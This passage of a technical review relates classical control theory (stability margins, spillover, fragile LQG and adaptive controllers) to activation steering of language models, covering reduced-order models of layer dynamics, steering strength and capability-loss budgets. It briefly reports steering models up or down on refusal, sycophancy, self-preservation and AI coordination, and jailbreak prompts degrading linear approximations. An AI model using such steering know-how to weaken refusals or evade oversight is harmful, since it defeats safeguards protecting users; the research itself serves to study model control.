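| 5 | 9.1% | 0.65 | 3.4 times |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.87 | 1.7 times |
| 17 | 2.9% | just under 1 | 1.002 times |
| 20 | never settles | 1.03 | already unstable |

The condition guarantees stability up to a gain of about 17.02, which is almost the exact limit. It is usually more conservative, because it uses only the size of $T\Delta$ and ignores its angle. A loop that fails the test may still be stable if the timing of the error keeps it from reinforcing the oscillation.

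The guarantee is also much weaker when the engineer knows less about the error. Suppose an engineer uses the one-variable model from balanced truncation and knows only that its error never exceeds 0.232. The same reasoning then guarantees stability only up to a gain of $1/0.232$, or about 4.3. At that gain, the real plant settles about 10% short of its target. To justify a gain four times higher, the engineer would need to know the error at each frequency.

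Zulfiqar, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency-limited H2 Model Order Reduction Based on Relative Error* that relative error is the better measure when a reduced model will be used to design a controller, and that it has to be small only at the frequencies where the controller operates. Above those frequencies $T$ is close to 0, so even a large error has little effect. For example, $2/(s+1)$ is almost 100% wrong about the worked plant at 1,000 radians per second, but with a gain of 5 this hardly matters, because $T$ is only 0.01 there. The model must be most accurate around the crossover frequency, where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at about its original size. A timing error there can make the controller reinforce a deviation instead of correcting it. A simplified model that is good enough for one controller can therefore be useless for a more aggressive one.

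A robustness margin measures this tolerance. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate at crossover. With a gain of 5, the controller has a gain margin of 3.4 and a phase margin of about 43 degrees on the real plant, compared with an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 96 degrees on the simplified model. A designer who calculated the margins only on the simplified model would be much too confident. The 96-degree margin is useful only to someone who knows that the missing factor reduces it by more than half.

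### Spillover

A flexible structure such as a beam or a large solar panel has many patterns of vibration, called modes, each with its own frequency. Engineers usually design the controller for only the few slowest modes. In the 1970s, Mark Balas examined what happens to the others. The actuator can't push only the modes in the model, so it also shakes the ignored ones, an effect called control spillover. The sensor can't separate the modes, so its reading includes vibration from the ignored ones, which is called observation spillover.

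Together these create a feedback loop that nobody designed. Grüne and Meurer (2021), in *Finite-dimensional output stabilization for a class of linear distributed parameter systems*, write it out for a controller that estimates the variables it keeps, $x_s$, from a sensor reading. With $e$ for the error in that estimate and $x_f$ for the ignored variables,

$$\dot e = (A_s - LC_s)\,e - LC_f\,x_f, \qquad \dot x_f = A_f\,x_f - B_fK\,(x_s - e).$$

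The designer chooses the matrices $K$ and $L$ to make the loop stable on the simplified model. $C_f$ describes how strongly the ignored variables affect the sensor reading, and $B_f$ describes how strongly the actuator excites them. Together they create an extra feedback loop, in which the ignored variables corrupt the estimate and control actions based on that estimate excite the ignored variables. If either matrix is zero, this loop is broken, and ignored variables that die away by themselves cannot make the system unstable. If both are nonzero, even small values can cause instability in a lightly damped structure, where a vibration lasts long enough for many small pushes to add up.

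Grüne and Meurer apply a small-gain theorem to this extra loop. Their plants are unstable diffusion-reaction systems, such as a rod that generates heat as it conducts it. Grüne and Meurer compute a sufficient number of modes to keep, whereas most earlier work on such plants specified only "sufficiently many". Bajodek, Lhachemi and Valmorbida (2023), in *Design of low-dimensional controllers for high-dimensional systems*, prove a related result for a broader class of plants. Some finite number of variables is always enough to stabilise such a plant, even though the plant has infinitely many, and the result still holds when the model has small errors. They assume, among other things, that for any rate of decay, only finitely many modes grow or decay more slowly than that rate. An undamped beam violates this assumption because all of its infinitely many modes vibrate forever.

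Control spillover can invalidate a performance guarantee even when there is no sensor problem. Selivanov and Fridman (2023), in *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs*, simulate a one-metre aluminium beam with hinged ends and a two-centimetre piezoelectric patch that bends it under voltage. They give the controller exact knowledge of every mode it uses. They measure performance by a number $\gamma$, which requires that, over any period, the accumulated squares of vibration and control effort together not exceed $\gamma^2$ times the accumulated disturbance. Without control, the smallest $\gamma$ they can guarantee is about 380.

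For a controller designed on five modes, the calculated $\gamma$ is 6.97, which would be an improvement of more than fifty times. This value no longer holds when the simulation includes a sixth mode, or when it includes fifty. The beam stays stable but vibrates more than the calculation allows. Adding modes to the design does not fix this as long as the calculation leaves out the remaining ones. For a controller designed on eight modes, the calculated $\gamma$ is 7.16, which is also wrong.

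Selivanov and Fridman address this problem by treating the controller's own action as a disturbance to the modes it ignores. They calculate how strongly the control can shake each of those modes and add the total to the penalty for control effort, so the resulting controller pushes more gently. With eight modes in the model, $\gamma$ is about 20.2, and adding more modes can lower it only to about 18. This is almost three times worse than the simplified model's incorrect figure but still about nineteen times better than no control, and it holds for the whole beam. A formula bounds the total effect of the infinitely many ignored modes, so the designer doesn't have to simulate each one.

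### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

The beam controller failed because its model left out some of the beam's modes. In 1978 John Doyle showed that a controller can be fragile even when its model includes every variable and only one number is slightly wrong.

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises the average of squared errors plus squared control effort for a linear system subject to random noise. It usually cannot measure every internal variable, so it estimates the rest with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the system with noisy measurements. When a controller can measure every variable directly, the optimal design stays stable if the actuator is anywhere from half as strong as expected to arbitrarily stronger. It also tolerates 60 degrees of extra phase delay. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the controller has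 no guaranteed stability margins when it relies on estimates.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two variables. The first grows by itself and is also driven by the second. The second grows by itself and receives the control. The sensor measures only the first, with some noise. The designer chooses a number $q$ for how much errors matter compared with control effort, and a number $\sigma$ for how strong the disturbances are compared with the sensor noise. If the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

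$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}.$$

With $q$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, an actuator that is 6% too strong makes the system unstable. An excess of less than 0.1% is enough when both equal 1,000. Increasing them further makes the margin arbitrarily small, and an actuator that is slightly too weak causes the same problem.

Doyle also remarks that engineers had often lowered the penalty on control effort, or assumed stronger disturbances, to make a design less sensitive to error. In this example, both choices make the design more fragile. The same problem can occur in plants that are stable to begin with, and Doyle says such examples are easy to construct.

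The result means that an LQG controller's optimality on the model is no evidence of how much the real plant can differ from the model before the controller fails. Some designs may still be robust, so the designer has to check the margin of each one separately. Doyle suggests giving up some of the filter's optimality, for example by designing it for fictitious extra noise, so that the controller relies less on its model.

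### Controllers that retune themselves

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, which seems to offer a way around an inaccurate model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such schemes were stable. All the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly how many stages an input passes through before it affects the output, and an upper limit on the number of variables in the plant. Rohrs and colleagues tested the schemes on plants that violated these assumptions, including the worked plant.

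Their controller was designed for $2/(s+1)$ and applies $u = k_r r + k_y y$ to the plant, where $r$ is again the target and $y$ the measured output. It compares $y$ with the output of a reference model, $3/(s+3)$, which shows how the plant should respond. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that gain multiplies. At the start of the simulations, $k_r$ was 1.14 and $k_y$ was −0.65. If the gains had stayed there, the loop would have been stable by a wide margin. A fixed $k_y$ has the same effect on stability as a gain of $k = -k_y$ in the earlier example, so the loop becomes unstable only when $k_y$ is below −17.03.

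However, the gains did not stay there. In one simulation, the target was constant at 2.0 and the measured output contained a small oscillation of 0.5 at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but $k_y$ kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The cause is that the oscillation appears both in the error and in the signal that multiplies it. The product of two oscillations with the same frequency does not average to zero:

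$$\text{average of } \sin(\omega t)\,\sin(\omega t + \varphi) \;=\; \tfrac12\cos\varphi.$$

The product has a constant part unless the two oscillations are a quarter of a cycle out of phase. The controller adds up this constant part over time, so the gain moves steadily in one direction.

A constant target does not prevent this. In the steady state, the output equals the target whenever $k_r + k_y = 0.5$. The pair 1.15 and −0.65 satisfies this equation, and so does the pair 18.5 and −18, which makes the real plant unstable. With a constant target, the controller gets no information that favours one pair over the other, so even a slight disturbance can move it along the line between them. A target that varied enough at low frequencies would provide that information.

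Rohrs and colleagues found that the drift occurred at every disturbance frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance and a target of zero. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains after control, so halving that remainder makes the system last four times as long. They also replaced the fast factor with a slower, less damped one, $100/(s^2+8s+100)$, which lowers the limit on a constant gain from 17.03 to 4.36. With a disturbance of only 0.1, the gain drifted more slowly, but it started closer to the limit, and the system failed after about the same time.

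The loop can also become unstable when the target oscillates at a particular frequency. At 16.1 radians per second, where the plant delays its output by half a cycle, the adaptive controller kept increasing its response to the oscillation until the loop became unstable. The loop remained stable when the target oscillated at 8 radians per second.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. Researchers responded with modified versions. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive systems as the latest milestone. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes such margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for a class of linear plants in which the controller can measure every internal variable. Measuring every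 variable is a strong requirement, and it also separated the optimal controllers with good margins from Doyle's fragile ones.

The drift is hard to detect from the output alone, because the controller appeared to work well for most of the simulation. An engineer who also monitored the gains could have seen the drift in time to freeze them or switch to a fixed backup controller.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to lower the gain. In the worked example, lowering it from 17 to 5 leaves room for the loop's gain to rise by a factor of 3.4, but raises the steady error from 3% to 9%. Selivanov and Fridman's extra penalty on control effort is a more careful version of the same idea, reducing the control input according to how much the ignored modes would respond.

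Filtering can reduce the loss of accuracy. Balas suggested filtering the sensor signal to remove the frequencies of the ignored modes, which breaks the unwanted loop. But the filter adds its own delay, which can outweigh the benefit. In the worked plant, adding a simple low-pass filter that begins to weaken signals at 1 radian per second lowers the highest stable gain from 17.03 to 8.65. A much slower filter, which starts at 0.1 radians per second, raises that limit to about 44.9. The steady error can then be as low as 1.1%, but the controller reacts several times more slowly. Filtering did not fix the adaptive controllers. Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the plant's output left the basic problem in place, and that filtering the error only moved the dangerous inputs to a lower frequency.

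Another option is to design the controller on the simplified model but check it on the full one. Benner, Mitchell and Overton (2018), in *Low-Order Control Design using a Reduced-Order Model with a Stability Constraint*, tried this on twelve heat-flow problems from a public test set. The full models had between 2,025 and 4,489 variables, and the reduced ones had between 256 and 484. Each controller had ten internal variables, two to four measurements and two control inputs. When the design software used only the reduced models, its controllers failed to stabilise the full model in five of the twelve problems. Several versions of the software failed on the same five, so the cause was information missing from the reduced models rather than one program's search method.

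Benner and colleagues then required every controller to stabilise both models, while still judging its performance on the reduced one. All twelve controllers now stabilised the full model. Calculating performance on the full model would have been impractical, because the work grows with the cube of the number of variables. Checking stability took surprisingly little computation, because the software only has to find the mode that grows fastest or dies away most slowly, which it can do by repeatedly multiplying vectors by a matrix of mostly zeros. The better of two versions of the method took between 0.05 and 6.8 times as long as the standard software did with the reduced model alone. On seven of the problems, it also achieved the best performance of all the methods compared, as measured on the reduced model.

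This makes a small controller much easier to trust, because the full model is needed only during the design and the finished controller still has ten variables. But the check is only as good as the full model. A heat-flow model with 4,489 variables still only approximates a real plate, so the controller needs some margin even after it passes the check.

Developers of a language model have the advantage of being able to test a controller on the actual system. However, they lack the single calculation that determines a linear system's stability for every starting point and every bounded disturbance. Because a language model is nonlinear, testing a controller on a thousand prompts directly shows only how it behaves on those prompts. To draw conclusions about other prompts, developers would need a simplified model whose error they can bound, as engineers have for the beam.

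## Can a large language model be described by a small model of its internal dynamics?

Unlike with beams and heated plates, anyone who runs a language model can compute how each layer responds to a small change in its input, without guessing at materials or friction. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used these computed responses to build a reduced-order model of GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. The reduced-order model keeps 32 numbers per layer and predicts how strongly a small change at each layer affects the final activation.

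### Treating depth as time

In this model, the layers are the time steps, and the state is the activation of the prompt's last token, which has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2-large. Attention also uses the other tokens' activations, so Nettasinghe and Joseph freeze those at their unsteered values. Freezing them loses no accuracy within a single pass, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so steering the last token doesn't change the others.

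With the context frozen, each layer is a function that turns 1,280 numbers into another 1,280. The function is nonlinear, but a smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough distance. Nettasinghe and Joseph run the model on a prompt, record the unsteered activations, and replace each layer with its linear approximation around them. If $\delta x_\ell$ is the deviation from the unsteered activation before a layer, then

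$$\delta x_{\ell+1} \approx A_\ell\,(\delta x_\ell + v_\ell u_\ell).$$

Here $v_\ell$ is a steering vector scaled to length 1, and $u_\ell$ is the strength of the push at that layer. The Jacobian matrix $A_\ell$ gives the change in each output number per unit of change in each input number.

The Jacobian has 1.6 million entries, so Nettasinghe and Joseph project it onto 32 directions per layer. The first is the steering vector. To find the other 31, they push along the steering vector, follow the disturbance through the later layers' average Jacobians, and keep the directions into which it spreads. Using these directions predicted the model's responses better than using 31 random ones. Each layer is then reduced to a 32-by-32 matrix and a short vector for the push. The method selects the 31 directions only by what the input excites. Unlike balanced truncation, it ignores what the output depends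 on and gives no error bound.

The reduced model gives a gain for each layer, which is the change in a final reading per unit of push applied before that layer. The reading is the dot product of the final activation with the final layer's steering vector. Suppose a model has three layers and its reduced version keeps only one direction, along which the layers multiply any deviation by 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn. A push before the third layer passes only through that layer, so its gain is 2. A push before the second layer has a gain of $1 \times 2 = 2$, and a push before the first has a gain of $0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 1$.

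### Thirty-two dimensions in GPT-2

Nettasinghe and Joseph compared predicted and measured gains on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. They used separate sets of prompts for computing the steering vectors, building the reduced model and measuring the gains. To measure each gain, they ran the model once with a push of 0.1 added before one layer and once with it subtracted, then divided the difference between the two final readings by 0.2.

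They judged the predictions mainly by correlation. Rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the layers in the right order, and linear correlation is 1 if predicted and measured gains lie on a straight line.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per activation | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 768 | about 0.77 | about 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
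| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The reduced model has 32 dimensions in every row, so it covers a smaller share of the larger models' dimensions, yet it describes those models better. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that wider models may respond more evenly because they are more redundant, but they say their results don't prove this. Most of the improvement comes between the medium and large models. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a scaling law, and the largest is about 90 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. The trend is also clearer in the averages than in individual tasks, since some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models.

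On some tasks the gain rises almost steadily with depth, so any prediction that rose with depth would get a rank correlation near 1. Tasks where the gain levels off or falls again are a harder test, and the reduced model's rank correlation in GPT-2-large is at least 0.99 on those too.

A more serious limitation is that the predicted and measured curves are averages over different sets of prompts, so their match doesn't show that the reduced model can predict the effect on an individual prompt. An average would hide inputs on which a vector backfires, like those in Tan and colleagues' tests. The reading is also internal, and because a push persists in the residual stream, the reading can rise even if no later layer responds to the push and the text stays the same.

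### Spreading a push across layers

In a linear model the effects of pushes at different layers simply add up. If $h$ is the list of gains and $u$ the list of pushes, the final reading shifts by $h \cdot u$. Nettasinghe and Joseph measure the energy of a schedule as the sum of its squared pushes. The schedule that reaches a target shift $\Delta y$ with the least energy is

$$u^\star = \frac{\Delta y}{\|h\|^2}\,h, \qquad \text{with energy} \quad \frac{(\Delta y)^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

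It pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. Any other schedule with the same effect equals this one plus a part perpendicular to $h$, which costs energy without moving the reading. For the three-layer model with gains of 1, 2 and 2 and a target shift of 3, the options are:

| Schedule | Pushes | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to gain | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1.00 |
| Equal at every layer | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.08 |
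| One of the two best layers | 0, 1.5, 0 | 2.25 |
| The worst layer only | 3, 0, 0 | 9.00 |

Equal pushes do nearly as well here because the gains are similar. In GPT-2-large the differences were much larger. Nettasinghe and Joseph kept each schedule's proportions and searched for the smallest overall strength that reached the target in the full model. The reduced model's schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Equal pushes generally needed more, often two to five times as much. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much, and pushing only at an early or random layer could take several orders of magnitude more.

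These ratios suggest that GPT-2-large's sensitivity varies a lot between layers, and a developer who steers every layer equally wastes most of the energy. In a linear system, equal pushes use twice the minimum energy when the standard deviation of the gains equals their average, and five times the minimum when it is double the average. But energy measures only the size of the pushes, not their side effects. A schedule that concentrates on sensitive layers could have side effects as large as those of a stronger push elsewhere.

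### Linearity in newer and larger models

Researchers have also described much larger models as linear, but in different senses. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed linear systems that almost exactly reproduce a model's output for a given prompt. The method freezes every nonlinear part of the model at the value it takes on that prompt. The relative error was about one in a million at standard precision, and the largest model tested was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

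This is less useful for steering than it sounds, because a frozen system can mispredict the effect of a change. Many models use the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which equals 0.731 at $x = 1$. Freezing the sigmoid there gives $0.731x$, which is exact at that point. If steering raises $x$ to 1.1, the frozen version predicts an increase of 0.073, while the true increase is 0.094. The ordinary linear approximation predicts 0.093. Golden notes that frozen systems are accurate only at the input itself, not near it, and that every input sequence needs a new one.

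A controller needs approximations that remain valid when the prompt changes, since computing new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, examined whether the same layer has similar Jacobians on different prompts. They computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and compared every pair. Their score uses the singular value decomposition $J = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, in which $V$ holds the input directions to which the layer responds, $\Sigma$ the strength of each response, and $U$ the directions in which the responses come out. For the $m$ strongest responses of two Jacobians, the score is

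$$\mathrm{sim}_m = \frac{\|(U_1\Sigma_1)^{\mathsf T}\,U_2\Sigma_2\|_*}{\|\Sigma_1\|_F\,\|\Sigma_2\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the product's singular values, and each factor in the denominator is the square root of a sum of squared strengths. The score ranges from 0, when the output directions have nothing in common, to 1, when the directions and their relative strengths match.

For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, clouds, agreement was more consistent across layers, with scores of about 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, where the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions. They also compared Jacobians on code and legal prompts in Qwen2.5-32B. The Jacobians agreed more for prompts of the same kind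 than for prompts of different kinds, such as code and Japanese text. The researchers also steered a 70-billion-parameter model, but the largest model in which they compared Jacobians had 32 billion parameters.

High scores show that a layer tends to respond in the same directions whatever the prompt, but they don't show whether the same push produces the same response, because the formula leaves out $V$. Suppose a layer copies the first input number to the first output on one prompt, and copies the second input number to the first output on another. Both responses have the same direction and strength, so the score is 1. Yet a push on the first input number has its full effect on the first prompt and none on the second.

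A linear model can still be large. The Jacobian of one layer of Llama-3-8B has 16.8 million entries. Skifstad and colleagues built a feedback controller from such Jacobians, and it stores a matrix of the same size for each layer, about 2 gigabytes in total.

Separate evidence suggests that far fewer dimensions could be enough. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together to see how a small disturbance changes from the first layer to the last. They summarised the result by its effective rank, which is 10 if ten directions share the response equally and the others contribute nothing. The effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B, which has about 4 billion effective parameters, and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. An untrained copy of OLMo had an effective rank of about 326,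 so training produces most of this compression.

The effective rank was about 436, however, for a push at the last layer of Llama, so the number of dimensions that a reduced model needs may depend on where the controller acts. Effective rank also gives little weight to weak responses, so a direction that carries 1% of the total barely affects it, even if that direction determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

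### From a good fit to an error bound

Correlation doesn't detect errors in overall scale, which matter for a guarantee. If the predicted gains are 1, 2 and 2 and the real ones are 4, 8 and 8, both correlations are perfect, although every prediction is too small by a factor of four. This is harmless when choosing a schedule, because Nettasinghe and Joseph adjust the overall strength on the real model. Errors in the relative sizes of the gains also do little harm. If the angle between the predicted and real lists of gains is $\theta$, the schedule needs $1/\cos^2\theta$ times the minimum energy, or 1.23 times when the cosine is 0.9. In a feedback loop, however, a fourfold error can cause instability. The plant with the ignored fast part, controlled with a gain of 5, becomes unstable if that gain is multiplied by more than 3.4.

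The small-gain condition also requires a bound on the worst-case error, but the GPT-2 experiments measured only one reading for pushes along one direction. They don't show how the same push changes the rest of the activation. A reduced model could predict the toxicity reading perfectly and still miss an effect on the language model's ability to do arithmetic, much as the beam controller's model missed the sixth mode.

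Skifstad and colleagues come closer to what control engineers would want. They derive a limit on how far a steered activation can be from its planned path, by adding up the errors that arise at each layer and allowing for how much the later layers amplify them. The error $r_k$ from the linear approximation at layer $k$ satisfies

$$\|r_k\| \le \tfrac12 L_k \|\delta z_k\|^2,$$

where $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from the activation at which they computed the Jacobian, and $L_k$ measures how sharply the layer curves. Because the deviation enters as a square, doubling it can quadruple the error. This is why results for small pushes don't automatically extend to strong ones. Nettasinghe and Joseph mostly used pushes of 0.1 and tried none above 0.5. Skifstad and colleagues set their steering targets in proportion to the gap between the average wanted and unwanted activations, up to 2.5 times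 that gap in some tests.

In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual error stayed within the limit at every layer. But the researchers had to estimate $L_k$ from the largest value in a sample of runs. A prompt outside the sample could have a larger one, so the limit is not a true worst case. The linear approximations were less accurate on jailbreak prompts, and on Japanese prompts with a planned path taken from code, which made the limit too loose to guarantee much. The actual error remained stable on these prompts.

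Nettasinghe and Joseph call their model "deliberately local" and say it is not a general law of how transformers compute. They recommend using it to design an intervention and then checking the result on the full model, as Benner and colleagues did with their heat-flow controllers. With a language model, however, the check covers only the prompts tested.

### Beyond a single token

All these results concern the pass that produces one token. Between passes the model chooses a token, which is not a smooth operation. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the difference on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They slightly disturbed the vectors that represent the prompt and compared the results with an undisturbed run. Through the middle layers of one pass, the effect was almost exactly proportional to the size of the disturbance (the fitted exponent was 0.993,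 where 1 is perfectly linear). They found the same behaviour within a pass in a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

The pattern across tokens was very different. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so two undisturbed runs would have been identical. In about 90% of pairs, the disturbed run at first produced the same text as the original, and the gap between their activations could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the two runs quickly separated. If the two best tokens score 2.00 and 1.98, a push that raises the second score by 0.01 leaves the text unchanged, while one that raises it by 0.03 changes the token, and every later pass takes the new token as input. A linear model cannot represent such a jump. When a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a push changes those probabilities smoothly, but each answer still either contains the new token or doesn't.

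The state also becomes much larger. Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single activation can't adequately describe a model in the middle of an answer, because attention draws on the whole preceding context. Freezing that context was harmless for one pass, but it no longer works once the context includes steered tokens. When the researchers limited attention to a moderate number of recent tokens, the disturbed prompt eventually fell outside that range and the runs never separated.

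One way around these problems is to use longer time steps. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a linear rule that predicts how activations change from one sentence to the next. Its errors fell into several distinct clusters, which suggested that the model follows different rules at different stages of its reasoning. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted a model of this kind to systems with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They compress the activation at the end of each sentence into a short vector $z_t$, which then follows

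$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}.$$

The label $s_t$ indicates which of a few regimes is active, and it switches at random with fixed probabilities. Predictions improved as the number of regimes rose from one to a few, and then levelled off. Models trained for reasoning used the equivalent of about five or six equally common regimes. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the switching model did worse than a single linear rule, so its advantage depended on the order of the reasoning.

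The fitted model is already useful for monitoring. Harrasse and colleagues used it to abandon lines of reasoning that looked likely to fail. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this beat the usual method of generating several answers and taking the most common one. Transplanting the reasoning models' fitted dynamics into the original models also improved the original models' results on hard problems. However, the equation has no term for a steering controller's push, so it only predicts the next sentence's activation when nobody intervenes. To design a controller, engineers would have to add that term and fit it on steered answers, because a strong push could move a language model into a regime that never appears in its ordinary reasoning.

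## How far can a steering vector move a model, and what else moves with it?

Developers don't yet have a reduced-order model that predicts how steering affects a whole answer, so they can't calculate how strongly to steer. Instead, researchers add a vector at several strengths and grade the resulting text. Most of these tests use open-loop steering, with one vector at a fixed strength in each run.

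### Too weak, useful, too strong

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 target behaviours and 50 prompts. A separate language model classified each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. If the target behaviour is using emojis, for example, an under-steered answer has none, a successful one is sensible and has a few, and an over-steered one breaks down into a row of emojis. As steering strength rises, under-steered answers become rarer and over-steered ones more common, so the success rate climbs and then falls in an inverted U.

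When Fan and colleagues pooled all behaviours and prompts, the success rate was low at every strength. Overall it was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and on how they made the vector. These figures understate what careful tuning can achieve, because the useful range of strengths differs a lot between behaviours and somewhat between prompts. For some behaviours, the range is so narrow that a small increase turns under-steering into over-steering. Strength also has no standard scale. In two of the models, vectors made from a probe's weights needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors.

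Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the inverted U with a simplified language model, which has learned the exact probability $p(z \mid c)$ of each next token $z$ after each context $c$. In this model, steering with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

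$M(z)$ is token $z$'s average log-probability in the examples of the wanted behaviour minus its average in the contrasting examples. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average over all tokens. But steering also raises that average, so eventually only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

Suppose a vector steers a model towards pirate speech, and that each added unit of strength multiplies the odds of a mildly pirate-like word over an ordinary one by 10, and the odds of "arr" over an ordinary one by 100.

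| Strength | Ordinary word | Mildly piratical word | "Arr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

At strength 1 the model sounds like a pirate, and at strength 3 it outputs little except "arr". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept reach their peak probability at a lower strength than words inside it, which suggests a useful range between the two peaks. The position of each peak depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The proof makes the unrealistic assumption that no two concepts share words, but the predicted patterns also appeared in eleven real language models.

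The effects of a badly chosen steering strength appear early in an answer. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the first six tokens. For behaviours not in its training data, it predicted the outcome of steering with a score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. A developer could therefore abandon many bad settings without generating the whole answer.

### A budget for lost capability

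A steering strength that produces the right behaviour may still damage the model's other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on this damage before choosing the strength. Raj tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, desire for self-preservation, preference for immediate reward and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

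In each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect on the behaviour, then the strength that moved the behaviour furthest without lowering accuracy by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three protected tests, which cover academic knowledge, school science and everyday events. The loss had to stay within the limit even at the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval. If no strength qualified, Raj left the model unsteered.

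Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. To pass, an intervention had to move the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the same budget.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Passed both tests | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

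With a limit of 1 point of capability loss, steering still moved the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 stayed within the limit, so capability loss was the main obstacle.

Part of that obstacle is statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1 point below zero, so the intervention is on the edge of failing the strict budget. To fail the 3-point budget in this way, steering would have to change about 35% of the answers. Larger tests might show that more interventions meet the strict budget.

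Steering changed behaviour modestly. Raj measured the change with questions that offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. On average, steering moved the probability of that answer by 12 percentage points in the intended direction, with averages of 16 to 17 points in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 8 to 9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels, had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the direction of the push as well as its size.

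Capability loss limits how strongly a developer can steer a model, much as instability limits a controller's gain. Unlike a plant's stability limit, which is fixed, Raj's limit depends on how much capability loss is tolerated, and raising that tolerance from 1 point to 3 more than doubled the number of steered cases. Raj also could not have measured a gain margin, because open-loop steering has no feedback loop. The pass rates measure performance on new questions of the same kind, not how much the model or its users could change before steering failed.

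### Damage outside the protected tests

A budget limits losses only in the abilities that the chosen tests measure. Raj tried the interventions selected under the 3-point budget on grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Each condition used only 64 problems, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more under stronger steering. Accuracy may have fallen more on mathematics than on the protected tests because the model had to write out a calculation while the vector was applied at every token.

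Raj found another problem when testing open-ended answers. The models answered 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

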